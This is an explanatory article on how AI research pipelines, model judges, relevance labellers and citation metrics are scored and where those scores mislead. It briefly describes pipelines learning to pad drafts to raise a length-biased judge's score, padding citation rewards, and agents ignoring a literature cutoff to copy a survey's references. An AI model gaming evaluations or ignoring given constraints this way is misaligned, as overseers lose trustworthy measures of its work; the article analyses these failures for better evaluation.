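# How AI-generated research ideas and automated research pipelines are scored, and where the scores mislead

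## What is being scored, and the terms needed to read a score

Automated research is the use of language models for research tasks such as searching the literature, proposing ideas, running experiments and writing papers. A *research pipeline* is a system in which models carry out several of these tasks in sequence. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one well-known pipeline, The AI Scientist, produced complete papers for roughly $15 each.

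At that price, pipelines soon produce more than people can read, so developers score almost everything that comes out of them. Some systems now use these scores to guide their own work. Kong and colleagues describe ARIS, a workflow that ran more than 20 experiments overnight and revised its draft through repeated rounds of review. The draft's score rose from 5.0 to 7.5 over those rounds. Whether the research improved by a similar amount depends on what the score measured.

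### One topic through a pipeline

Suppose a group gives a pipeline the topic of getting a language model to signal when its answer is probably wrong. The example is invented, but its early steps follow the agent that Si, Yang and Hashimoto describe in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024).

The pipeline starts by querying a database and collecting 120 papers. A model scores each paper from 1 to 10 for relevance and passes the best ones on. At this stage, a specialist can score the list of papers, or a program can compare it with the references of a published survey. Scoring usually produces *reference precision*, the share of listed papers that are relevant, and *reference recall*, the share of relevant papers that are listed. If 90 of the 120 papers are relevant and the field holds 300 relevant papers, precision is 75% and recall is 30%.

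A model writes thousands of short ideas with some of those papers in its prompt. A program removes near-duplicates, and the model expands the remaining ideas into proposals. One suggests asking a model the same question in three languages and treating disagreement among the answers as a warning. This is a *research idea*, a short proposal of a problem and a method that precedes any experiment. Experts can score it, and so can a *model judge*, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. Either may also score a *human comparison set*, ideas that people wrote on the same topic, as a baseline for the scores of the model's ideas.

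The pipeline then filters the proposals. For each one, it retrieves the ten most similar papers, asks a model whether any of them is equivalent to the proposal, and removes the proposal if even one is. Another check removes plans that contradict themselves or need more hardware than a university laboratory has. The filter's verdicts can also be scored, since a specialist can look for earlier papers that it missed.

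A model judge then ranks the remaining proposals. It compares them in pairs over five rounds, always pairing proposals with similar running totals, and each win earns a point. Researchers can later compare this ranking with the experts' ranking or with how the ideas turned out.

Our three-language idea wins and goes on to *execution*, meaning that someone or something carries out the experiments it proposes. Suppose the warning catches 62% of wrong answers, and the best existing method (the baseline) catches 58%. The objects being scored are now code, logs and numbers. A program can rerun the code, but Kong and colleagues point out that generated code can run while implementing the wrong algorithm. In formal mathematics, a proof checker decides whether a proof is correct, so nobody has to rely on a model's opinion. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) draws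 this contrast.

Finally, the pipeline writes a paper, which conference referees or an *automated reviewer* can review. An automated reviewer is a model judge that reads a complete paper and recommends acceptance or rejection. The citations can have separate scores. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support the claims they sit beside, and *citation recall* is the share of claims that have such support. A paper can do well on both and still rest on a stale idea, because neither score measures novelty.

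### The qualities that raters score

**Novelty** is how much an idea differs from existing work. On the five-level scale in *NoveltyScope* (2026), an idea scores 1 if every aspect of it already exists in prior work. It can score 3 by using known approaches in a new combination or setting, but it needs aspects that existing work lacks to score 4. The three-language idea would probably get a 3 if earlier papers had used disagreement among repeated answers in a single language. Judging novelty also requires a cutoff date for existing work. Si and colleagues told their reviewers to count everything online before July 2024.

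**Feasibility** is whether someone can carry out the idea, but definitions vary. Si and colleagues' review form defines it as whether a typical doctoral student could do the project in one to two months, with plenty of access to commercial models but few processors. *More Than Can Be Said* (2026) defines it as whether the core technical path is achievable, regardless of time and cost. *Agentic-Ideation* (2026) includes the likelihood of success, which other forms score separately. A sound project that needs two years of work would score low under the first definition and high under the second, so readers need to check each form's definition before comparing feasibility scores.

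**Significance**, which some forms call impact or excitement, is how important the problem and the contribution are. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) counts how likely researchers or practitioners are to use the idea. *More Than Can Be Said* judges it by theoretical depth and explicitly excludes short-term citations and breadth of application.

**Expected effectiveness** is a forecast of whether the method will beat existing baselines. On Si and colleagues' ten-point scale, a 6 means a decent chance of moderate gains on a few benchmarks.

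**Overall quality** is a separate judgment, seldom an average of the other scores. Si and colleagues tied it to publication, with a score of 6 meaning just above the acceptance threshold of a major conference. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked experts which of two ideas they would rather invest time and resources in.

Only part of each quality is open to checking before execution.

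| Quality | Open to checking beforehand | Has to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Whether a known paper already contains the idea | Whether the version that finally works is still new |
| Feasibility | Whether the data, models and equipment exist; whether the plan is consistent | Whether the work fits the time and budget |
| Significance | Whether the problem is open and matters to the field | Whether anyone uses the result |
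| Expected effectiveness | Whether the proposed mechanism is plausible | Whether the method beats the baseline |
| Overall quality | Which idea experts would choose to pursue | Whether the finished work holds up |

A novelty check can show that an idea is not new by finding one matching paper, but finding none doesn't prove the idea is new, because the search may have missed a match.

### Scoring one idea, or choosing between two

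In *pointwise* judging, the rater scores each item on its own, for example as 6 out of 10. In *pairwise* judging, the rater compares two items and picks the better one.

Pointwise scores are less reliable when raters use the scale differently. Suppose a strict rater would give idea A a 4 and idea B a 5, and a lenient rater would give them 7 and 8. Both think B is better, but if the lenient rater sees only A and the strict rater sees only B, A wins by 7 to 5. Pairwise judging avoids this problem but doesn't measure how good either idea is, and the better of two ideas may still be poor. Some forms therefore include a "both bad" option.

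Fifty ideas need 50 pointwise scores but make 1,225 possible pairs, so pipelines use tournaments to reduce the number of comparisons. Five rounds of 25 comparisons, for example, total 125. Model judges may also favor whichever item comes first, so *Chain of Ideas* (2024) has its judge compare every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. If a judge always picked the first item, each idea would win once and the pair would tie.

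### Chance, correlation and agreement

An accuracy figure means little without its *chance level*, the score that guessing would earn. For a choice between two items, this is 50%. Guessing gets 12 or more of 20 pairs right about a quarter of the time, so 60% accuracy is weak evidence of skill on 20 pairs but strong evidence on 2,000. Uneven categories change the score that can be earned without skill. If a conference rejects 75 of 100 papers, a reviewer that always answers "reject" is right 75% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* corrects for this by averaging the success rates on accepted papers (here 0%) and rejected papers (100%), which gives this reviewer a score of 50%.

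Ties also shift the chance level. In the *Ideation Arena* data, experts chose the first idea in 44.43% of comparisons and the second in 44.95%, and called a tie in 10.62%. A random guesser could give the three verdicts at these rates, earning a full point for matching the expert and half a point when only one of the two calls a tie. The guesser would score about 41.1% from matches and about 9.5% from half points, which together reproduce the 50.57% baseline that Chen and colleagues report.

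*Correlation* measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Its usual form, for scores x and y with means x̄ and ȳ, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Suppose experts score five ideas 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a model judge scores the same ideas 6, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The numerator of r is 9 and the denominator is √(10 × 10) = 10, so r is 0.9. Spearman's correlation applies the same formula to ranks and also gives 0.9 here. Yet the model never gives an idea the same score as the experts, and its scores are three points too high on average. With a pass mark of 6, the experts would pass one idea and the model four. A high correlation is good enough for ranking ideas, but it can be badly misleading for deciding which ones pass.

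*Percentage agreement* is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to inflate, because raters who nearly always say "no" will agree most of the time whatever they look at. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for that:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement chance would produce, and negative when raters disagree more than chance would explain. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people judge ten items as 0 or 1 and agree on six, so observed disagreement is 0.4. Between them they used 0 fourteen times and 1 six times. Two of those twenty verdicts drawn at random would differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 / (20 × 19), or 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4/0.442, or 0.095, which means their 60%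 agreement is only slightly better than chance. If they had used 0 and 1 ten times each and still agreed on six items, chance disagreement would have been 0.526 and alpha 0.24.

Alpha also handles more than two raters, missing scores and numerical scales, where it can count scores of 6 and 7 as a smaller disagreement than scores of 2 and 9. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.8. These thresholds are conventions, and how much disagreement is acceptable depends on the decision being made.

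### From pairwise wins to a rating

A leaderboard has to turn thousands of pairwise verdicts into one number per system. Most use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)))

A computer searches for the strengths that make the observed results most probable. If there are only two competitors and A won three of their four comparisons, a − b is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1, and the formula returns 75%.

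Elo ratings, familiar from chess, are the same model on a wider scale. For a rating gap of D points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

*Ideation Arena* reports a rating of 1276.5 for one agent and 1099.5 for its underlying model used alone, a gap of 177 points. The agent's expected result against the model is therefore 1/(1 + 10^(−177/400)), or about 73.5%. Equal ratings give an expected result of 50%, while a gap of 100 points gives the higher-rated system about 64% and a gap of 400 gives it about 91%. Because the leaderboard counts a tie as half a win, the 73.5% is the agent's expected share of wins plus half its expected share of ties.

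Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, because adding 500 points to every system's rating changes no prediction. A rating of 1250 on one leaderboard therefore cannot be compared with 1250 on another, and the top system may only be the best of a weak group. The model also assumes that all competitors can be placed on a single scale of strength. If A beats B three times in four and B beats C three times in four, the model predicts that A beats C nine times in ten. Experts who prefer A to B for novelty, B to C for feasibility and C to A for significance would break that assumption, and the fitted ratings would not show this cycle.

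### Reliability and validity

A score can be wrong even when everything in the last two subsections is in order. *Rater agreement* is how often independent raters give the same verdict on the same item, or how close their verdicts are, and it is evidence of reliability. *Validity* is the extent to which a score measures the quality its users take it to measure.

Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, distinguish reliability from validity by the type of error involved. Random error, which scatters repeated scores, is a problem of reliability, while systematic error, which pushes them in one direction, is a problem of validity. Averaging reduces only random error. If a model judge adds two points to any idea from its own model family (a case of *self-preference*), the average of a hundred scores for one of those ideas that deserves a 5 will be close to 7.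 Si and colleagues warn that replacing human reviewers with models may amount to "trading variance for bias".

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a judge scores proposals by counting their words. Two copies of it always agree, so alpha is 1. Its scores may also correlate with expert scores, if careful researchers happen to write longer proposals. But anyone can raise a proposal's score by padding it, and a pipeline that revises its drafts to increase this score will learn to pad them.

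One way to detect such a judge is to edit the item and see whether the verdict changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, set two conditions. The verdict should stay the same when an edit doesn't affect the quality being judged, and it should change when an edit does. Most tests of model judges check only the first condition, which a judge that scored everything 6 would pass perfectly.

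The judge may not be at fault, either. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task, a metric and a claim. For our pipeline, the phenomenon might be skill at finding good research directions, the task might be writing one proposal from ten abstracts, the metric might be a model judge's mark out of ten, and the claim might be that this system has better ideas than another. If the judge rewards length, the metric is weak. But ten abstracts may also be nothing like the knowledge that a working researcher draws on, in which case the task would be a poor test of the phenomenon even with a flawless judge.

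Evidence for validity comes in several forms. A score has predictive validity if it predicts an outcome that matters, such as whether the three-language method beats its baseline. It has convergent validity if it correlates with another accepted measure of the same quality. For model judges, that measure has usually been human ratings. Chehbouni and colleagues object that human ratings may not be valid themselves, so agreement with them may not show that a model judge's scores are valid.

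## Scoring the papers a pipeline finds

A pipeline bases its ideas on the papers it collects, so a weak search can lead it to repeat work that the search missed. Evaluators score the search by counting the relevant papers it returned. That score can change a good deal depending on who decides which papers are relevant.

### From a pool of papers to a score

We calculated the example pipeline's recall of 30% by assuming that its field holds 300 relevant papers. Nobody can read a whole database to count the relevant papers, so evaluators use *pooling*. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) explains how pooling works at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly comparison of search systems that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991.

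Every competing system searches the same collection on the same topic and returns a ranked list. The organizers merge the top entries from all the lists into one pool. The person who wrote the topic then reads each document in the pool and labels it relevant or irrelevant. Any document outside the pool counts as irrelevant. The labelling typically takes six contractors two to four weeks.

Pooling therefore measures recall against only the relevant papers that the competing systems found between them. Suppose three pipelines search our topic and their merged lists contain 200 relevant papers. The pipeline that found 90 of them gets a recall of 45%, although its true recall is still 30%.

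Systems introduced after the labelling are at a disadvantage, because they may return relevant documents that no assessor has read. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested eight re-rankers, which are models that reorder an initial list of search results. Assessors had read at least 94% of the top-ten documents from five of them, but only 71% to 88% of those from the three versions of Rank1, a newer model that reasons in writing before it decides. Rank1 also scored worse on the human labels, and Meng and colleagues think unread relevant documents are the likely reason.

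### How the score changes when a model supplies the labels

*UMBRELA* (2024) introduced an open-source labelling tool of the same name, which reproduces a method used at Bing. The tool gives GPT-4o a query and a passage and asks for a grade from 0 to 3. A passage gets 0 if it is unrelated to the query, 1 if it is related but answers no part of it, 2 if it answers at least part of it, and 3 if it is also devoted to the query.

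In 2024, TREC ran a track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for passages and write answers from them. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) compared UMBRELA's grades with those of NIST's assessors on 27 of the track's topics. The pools held about 332 passages per topic.

| Grade | Passages per topic, human assessors | Passages per topic, UMBRELA |
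|---|---|---|
| 0 | 172 | 108 |
| 1 | 73 | 115 |
| 2 | 57 | 77 |
| 3 | 27 | 33 |

If grades 2 and 3 count as relevant, the assessors marked 84 passages per topic as relevant and UMBRELA marked 110. A system that returned the whole pool would have a precision of 25% on the human labels and 33% on UMBRELA's. If grade 1 counts too, precision rises to 47% and 68%.

A lenient labeller can lower recall, because it also counts more papers across the field as relevant. The specialist accepted 90 of our pipeline's 120 papers and 300 papers in the whole field. Suppose a model accepts 105 of the pipeline's papers and 420 in the field. Switching to the model's labels raises precision from 75% to 87.5% but lowers recall from 30% to 25%, even though the pipeline returned the same papers.

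Some of the disagreement comes from inferences that UMBRELA makes and human assessors don't. One query was about the change Marius made in the Roman empire, and one document described him through clues without naming him. UMBRELA gave it the top grade, and the assessor marked it irrelevant. Assessors also make mistakes. For a query about cancer rates on "the east coast", one of them gave the top grade to a document on people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with that grade. They had no budget for a second set of human labels, so their study can't show whether UMBRELA differs from an assessor more than another assessor would.

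### The dispute over replacing human assessors

TREC's organizers care most about the order in which labels put the competing systems. To compare two orders, they use Kendall's tau:

τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the rankings disagree on (1 − τ)/2 of the pairs.

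Upadhyay and colleagues scored 77 submissions with both sets of labels. Their main measure was nDCG@20, which adds up the grades of the first 20 results, gives less weight to results further down, and divides by the best total possible. The two resulting rankings of the submissions had a τ of 0.89, so they disagreed on about one pair in eighteen. For recall over the first 100 results, τ was 0.93. They concluded that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for measuring the overall performance of systems. They also tried having assessors read only the passages that UMBRELA hadn't rejected, with and without its grades in view. This cut the reading by about 40%, but the resulting system rankings were no closer to the fully manual ones than UMBRELA's were.

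Much of the high correlation comes from averaging over topics, which partly cancels out the errors on individual topics. The average τ for nDCG@20 was only 0.55 on single topics, but it was already 0.77 on random samples of nine. The evidence therefore supports using model labels to rank search systems over many topics, but it is much weaker for judging one pipeline's search on one topic.

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, use the same data to reject that conclusion. Some of the 77 submissions were so weak that any labeller would have put them near the bottom, and these easy cases push τ up. Among the 20 best systems, τ was 0.51, which means that UMBRELA's labels and the human labels ranked about one pair in four in opposite orders. The top system on UMBRELA's labels came fifth on the human labels. Agreement among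 the best systems matters because a researcher with a new search method has to show that it beats the best existing ones. Clarke and Dietz allow that chance may explain some of the differences, since 27 topics is a small sample. They also cite *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023), which reported a τ of 0.86 for the older GPT-3.5 and still argued against giving up human assessors.

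The following year's track had harder queries, each two or three sentences long, and five grades that depended on how many parts of the query a passage covered. In *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) again found that model labels and human labels ranked the systems similarly, and both put the same two search submissions on top. But agreement on individual passages was poor. The best automatic labeller gave the assessor's exact grade 34% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.21. Kappa, like Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is no better than chance. Another submission matched 32% of the grades with a kappa of only 0.01. The labellers were 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so newer ones may do better. Exact agreement is also harder to reach with five grades than with two. When passages were labelled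 only relevant or irrelevant, Meng and colleagues measured a kappa of 0.42 to 0.50 between UMBRELA and TREC's assessors.

For research pipelines, the most worrying follow-up is *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of model labels on a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset. The models leaned towards labelling documents relevant. Their labels were good enough to compare systems on measures that depend on rank, such as nDCG over the first ten results, but not on precision or recall over those ten. Precision and recall are the usual scores for a pipeline's reading list. The high τ for recall at TREC 2024 suggests that this problem doesn't always occur, but *NormasTCU* links it to specialized domains where relevant documents are scarce, as they are in many research topics.

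### When one model both ranks and labels

Soboroff's main objection would stand even if the correlations were higher. A search system and a labeller both predict which documents are relevant. If a model were the best available judge of relevance, developers would put it in the search system, and the evaluation would compare the model with itself.

If the model that selected the papers in our example pipeline later labels them for an evaluation, it will probably accept nearly all of them, and precision will be close to 100% even if the search was poor.

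Clarke's team designed a TREC 2024 entry to exploit this. They merged the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary searches, had GPT-4o grade them and compare the best ones in pairs, and submitted the resulting ranking. The entry placed 5th when scored with UMBRELA's labels and 28th when scored with the human assessors' labels.

To simulate everyone doing something similar, Clarke and Dietz then reordered every submission by UMBRELA's labels and scored the results with those same labels. Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on nDCG, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.68 to 0.72 when scored with human labels. Over the top 60 systems, τ between the two sets of scores was 0.63. Among the top five it was −0.40, meaning that seven of the ten pairs of systems were in opposite order.

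The reordering also raised the systems' scores on the human labels, so developers have a good reason to build UMBRELA into their search systems. Once they do, its labels are no longer an independent check on those systems.

Meng and colleagues tested for circularity with real re-rankers. They used each of their eight models as a labeller to score all eight, along with BM25, a standard keyword search. Each labeller tended to rate itself highest and then its own family. For example, the smaller and larger versions of a re-ranker called RankLLaMA each put themselves first and the other second. Using a labeller from another family didn't solve the problem. RankLLaMA and an older family, monoT5, rated each other well but put Rank1 much lower, in some cases close to BM25.

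Soboroff adds that no system can score higher than the answer key. If a pipeline finds a relevant paper that the labeller wrongly rejected, the paper counts as an error, so the pipeline loses points for improving on the labeller. He accepts that human labels have the same limit, but the systems under test may well contain the labelling model or one much like it, whereas they don't contain the human assessor. His argument allows an exception for a labelling model that has information the tested systems lack, for example from training on human labels for the same topics.

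### Published surveys as the answer key

Experts choose the papers in a survey article's reference list. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses these lists to score deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports with references.

One benchmark starts from 678 peer-reviewed surveys and the papers each one cites in its main text. For each survey, a model wrote a research request, with a cutoff date for the literature, whose ideal answer would be that survey. The benchmark uses 100 of these requests. After an agent writes its report, a program collects the links in it, a model picks out the scholarly articles and their titles, and the program compares these with the survey's references. For reference precision and recall, a paper counts as relevant only if the survey cites it. A match doesn't show that the paper supports the sentence citing it. *Deep Research,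 Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) measures that support separately, as citation precision and citation recall.

Li and colleagues collected the reports in July 2025. The last column below is precision multiplied by the number of references.

| System | Precision | Recall | References per report | Approximate matches per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 0.385 | 0.033 | 9.89 | 3.8 |
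| Gemini Deep Research | 0.145 | 0.036 | 32.42 | 4.7 |
| OpenAI o3 with search | 0.299 | 0.031 | 12.26 | 3.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet with search | 0.337 | 0.021 | 6.74 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 0.269 | 0.010 | 4.27 | 1.1 |

OpenAI's recall of 3.3% is low mostly because the reports cite few papers. If its 3.8 matches are 3.3% of the answer list, the list has about 3.8/0.033, or 115 papers. A report with ten references, all of them correct, would then have a recall of only 10/115, or about 9%. Li and colleagues give the average list as 153 papers, which would lower that ceiling to 6.5%. The two estimates of the list's length probably differ because recall is averaged over surveys, and one match raises recall more when a survey's list is short.

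For this reason, Li and colleagues treat recall as a secondary signal. Precision also depends on how many papers an agent lists, since an agent that lists only its few safest papers can score well. Gemini Deep Research cited more than three times as many papers as OpenAI's agent but matched about one more per report. A reader who wants a short, dependable list would prefer OpenAI's, while one who wants to miss as few papers as possible might accept Gemini's extra papers.

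These agents are now well out of date, but a newer benchmark limits recall in the same way. *Lacuna* (2026) applies the ReportBench method to 25 machine-learning surveys. The surveys cite about 140 papers each and the agents cited 6 to 16, so even 16 correct references would give a recall of about 11%. *Lacuna* treats precision and the total number of matches as more informative than recall alone.

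Agents can also contaminate the results by finding the source survey and copying its references. Li and colleagues saw models ignore the cutoff date and retrieve the survey, so they added an instruction not to cite it. *TaxoBench* (2026) reports 119 retrievals of the source survey across all 504 runs by seven agents on 72 surveys, 77 of them by Qwen. Most came from the weakest agents, so copying is unlikely to explain the best scores in that benchmark.

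A harder problem is that a survey's reference list doesn't include every relevant paper. Survey authors work to a chosen scope and a deadline, and they miss some relevant work. They also cite datasets, software and general background that someone searching for the topic may not want. Suppose an agent returns ten papers, of which the survey cites four, three more are relevant but uncited, and three are irrelevant. Its precision against the survey is 40%, although 70% of its papers are relevant. Similarly, OpenAI's 0.385 counts more than 60% of its references as wrong, but some of those may have been useful.

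This penalty most affects agents that search beyond the literature the survey authors know. For a pipeline that generates ideas, a method from a neighboring field may be the search's most valuable find, and ReportBench would count it as an error. Recall has a related weakness, because it gives every reference equal weight. Missing fifty background papers may do little harm to a research idea, but missing the one paper that already contains it leaves the pipeline proposing something that has already been published.

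Scores also vary widely by topic. *SurveyGraph* (2026) reports how many of the references chosen by SurveyForge, a system that writes surveys, also appeared in a benchmark's reference lists. The share was 86% for 3D Gaussian splatting (a way of rendering scenes), 60% for generative diffusion models, 44% for retrieval-augmented generation and 30% for multi-agent systems. A compact field may have a more settled set of papers to cite. Two systems' scores can be compared only if both were tested on the same topics.

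### Relevance criteria instead of a fixed list

*AstaBench* (2025), a suite of research tasks for AI agents, includes a paper-finding task that can give credit for papers that aren't on any list. Nobody has a complete set of answers for queries that describe the content of the papers wanted. Each of these queries comes with a weighted set of relevance criteria and a small, possibly empty, set of papers known to be good matches. For our topic, one criterion might be that the paper tests a language model's own signals of error. A model judge checks each paper against the criteria.

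This removes the penalty for papers that survey authors didn't cite, but it brings back the problems of model labels. A model also wrote the criteria. The benchmark's developers checked them by hand for a fifth of the queries and made mostly minimal changes, which is some evidence that the criteria are sensible. It doesn't show that the judge applies them as strictly as a specialist would, although the developers also found the criteria highly effective on queries for which people had labelled some papers. Recall remains uncertain however good the judge is, because a judge can only assess papers that someone has found.

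The agent has to supply a passage of evidence with each paper, taken from the paper itself or from one that cites it, and the judge decides from that passage without reading the full paper. The developers chose this design so that the score would reflect the agent's search and not the judge's ability to handle long documents. But an agent could earn credit for an irrelevant paper by picking a misleading passage.

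## Scoring citations, and why that differs from scoring ideas

A pipeline can find a relevant paper and still cite it for something the paper doesn't show. Citation scores measure how often this happens, but they don't measure the quality of the idea.

### From a report to a citation score

A citation checker splits a report into claims, matches each claim to the sources cited for it, fetches those sources and decides whether they support the claim. Each step involves choices that change the score.

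Suppose our example pipeline writes that disagreement among repeated answers predicts errors in arithmetic and in medicine, but that checking for it triples the cost. The two papers cited at the end of the sentence support everything except the cost. If the checker treats the sentence as one claim, citation recall is 0 out of 1. If it splits the sentence into three claims, recall is 2 out of 3. There is no agreed set of correct answers for how to split a sentence. *PaperTrail* (2026), which tests a tool for extracting claims, points out that no dataset lists every individual claim in its texts, so an extractor can lose marks for finding a valid claim that is missing from the reference list.

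Matching is easier when the writing model marks which words each citation covers. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) takes this approach and uses the resulting citation score as a training reward. For text without a citation, a model judge decides whether it needs one. An unsourced factual claim gets a recall of 0, while a transition, summary or step of reasoning gets full marks. Because the reward averages over all claims, a model could raise it by padding. If ten factual claims average 0.6, adding ten sentences that need no source would raise the overall average to 0.8. The training also rewards content, which may discourage padding.

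*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an audit of search engines and deep-research agents, got an error for about 15% of the web addresses when fetching sources, often because of a paywall or a dead link. It left those sources out of any calculation that needed the full text.

The last step is to judge whether the source supports the claim. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) uses three labels: accurate, minor error and major error. A minor error is a claim that has some basis in the source but goes beyond it, for example by generalizing a result from one language to all languages. Major errors include citing a paper on an unrelated topic or one that reached the opposite conclusion. Many scores have only two categories, so their designers must decide whether a claim with a minor error counts as supported.

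### DeepTRACE's two ratios

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues record their verdicts in two tables with a row for each statement and a column for each source. In the citation table C, a cell is 1 if the statement cites the source. In the support table S, a cell is 1 if the source supports the statement, whether or not the statement cites it. Multiplying the tables cell by cell leaves a 1 only where a citation is accurate, which gives two ratios:

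citation accuracy = Σ(C × S) / ΣC

citation thoroughness = Σ(C × S) / ΣS

Their worked example is an answer with seven statements, one of them filler, and five sources. The other six statements carry seven citations.

| Statement | Source cited | Does it support the statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | No |
| 3 | 3 | No |
| 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 5 | 5 | Yes |
| 6 | 4 | No |

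Four of the seven citations are accurate, so citation accuracy is 57%. The answer cites four of the ten supporting pairs in the support table, so thoroughness is 40%.

Citation accuracy is another name for citation precision, but thoroughness differs from citation recall. Four of the six statements (1, 2, 4 and 5) have a supporting citation, so recall is 4/6, or 67%. Thoroughness is lower because it counts every source that supports a statement, including those the answer didn't cite. Source 4 also supports statement 1, so omitting it lowers thoroughness even though source 1 is enough for a reader to check the statement.

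Neither ratio falls when a claim has no citation and no supporting source, because such a claim adds nothing to C or S. The audit therefore reports the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, which is 1/6 in the example. In the August 2025 results, YouChat's deep-research mode had a citation accuracy of 72.3% and a thoroughness of 83.5%, but 74.6% of its relevant statements had no support from any listed source.

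For the audit, a model judged about 80,000 times whether a cited source supported a statement. On 100 statements that people also checked, its verdicts correlated with theirs at 0.62. This is good enough to reveal large differences between systems, but it leaves a lot of room for error on any one citation.

### Redundant sources and joint support

DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research tasks, scores citations with a metric called FACT. FACT reports the share of citations that support their claims and the average number of these supporting citations per report, which it calls *effective citations*. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways these figures can mislead.

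The count of effective citations can reward redundancy. If a report cites an article and four websites that copied it, all five citations may pass, although the reader has only one source of evidence. A system that removes duplicates and weak sources gets a lower count. The count also can't exceed the number of citations in the report. Claude 3.5 with search had an accuracy of 93.80% but only 8.96 effective citations per task, whereas Shi and colleagues' own system, DualGraph, had an accuracy of 57.55% and 79.65 effective citations per task.

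The accuracy figure can be too low when a claim needs several sources. Suppose a proposal states that a warning method works in both English and Chinese, and cites one paper on each language. Neither paper supports the whole claim, so checking each citation alone gives 0 out of 2, even though the two papers together fully support it. DeepTRACE has the same weakness, because it also judges one source at a time.

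Shi and colleagues used this to explain why removing DualGraph's graph of what it has learned raised its citation accuracy from 57.55% to 61.15%. When they checked all of each claim's citations together in a sample of 20 cases, accuracy was 90.51% with the graph and 90.41% without it. This supports their explanation, but the sample is small and they were defending their own system. A joint check is also more lenient, since an irrelevant paper can pass if another paper cited with it supports the claim. Some of the rise from about 60% to about 90% may therefore come from bad citations that the joint check let through.

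The standard formula for citation precision, which *Wyvern* (2026) uses, tries to avoid both errors. Let f(c, R) be 1 if the set of sources R supports claim c, and 0 otherwise. A citation r in the set counts as correct if

f(c, R) = 1, and either f(c, {r}) = 1 or f(c, R without r) = 0.

A source counts if the cited sources together support the claim, and either that source is sufficient alone or the others don't support the claim without it. Both language papers now count. If the proposal adds an irrelevant third paper, that paper doesn't count, because it doesn't support the claim and the other two are sufficient without it. Precision is then 2/3.

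Redundant citations can still distort the score. Five copies of one sufficient article all count as correct, because each supports the claim alone. But if the proposal cites the English paper, a copy of it and the Chinese paper, the score drops to 1/3. Neither the English paper nor its copy is sufficient alone, and removing either changes nothing because the other remains, so only the Chinese paper counts as correct.

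DeepTRACE measures redundancy separately, as the smallest share of the listed sources that together support every statement any of them supports. In its worked example, three of the five sources are enough, so the score is 3/5. This measure would show that the five copies are redundant.

### Testing citation scores against experts

ScholarQA-CS2 is a benchmark within AstaBench that asks systems to answer computer-science questions with long, referenced reports. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scores four measures:

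- *Answer recall* is the share of necessary points that the report covers. A model compiles the list of points for each question.
- *Answer relevance* is the share of paragraphs that directly address the question.
- *Citation precision* has its usual meaning, and a citation that supports only part of a claim counts.
- *Citation recall* does too, but a claim counts only if its citations support all of it.

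The total is the average of the four measures, so citations make up half of it. If a system gains ten points on both citation measures and its content stays the same, its total rises by five.

Hwang and colleagues tested these scores against the judgments of five paid experts. In the main experiment, an expert read three reports on the same question, drawn from a pool of six systems, and ranked them by overall quality, with ties allowed. The 200 three-way comparisons yielded 600 pairs of reports, and two experts judged each pair.

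The experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. If one called a tie and the other chose a winner, that counted as a disagreement. Raters who picked at random among the three verdicts would agree on 33%. The benchmark's total score matched the experts' verdicts 51.6% of the time, nearly as often as the experts matched each other. That is a modest achievement because the experts themselves often disagreed.

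Hwang and colleagues also calculated Kendall's τ between the scores and the experts' preferences, first for whole systems and then for individual reports.

| Comparison | All pairs | Pairs on which the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of the six systems | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Ranking of five systems, without Elicit | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Individual reports | 0.25 | 0.36 |

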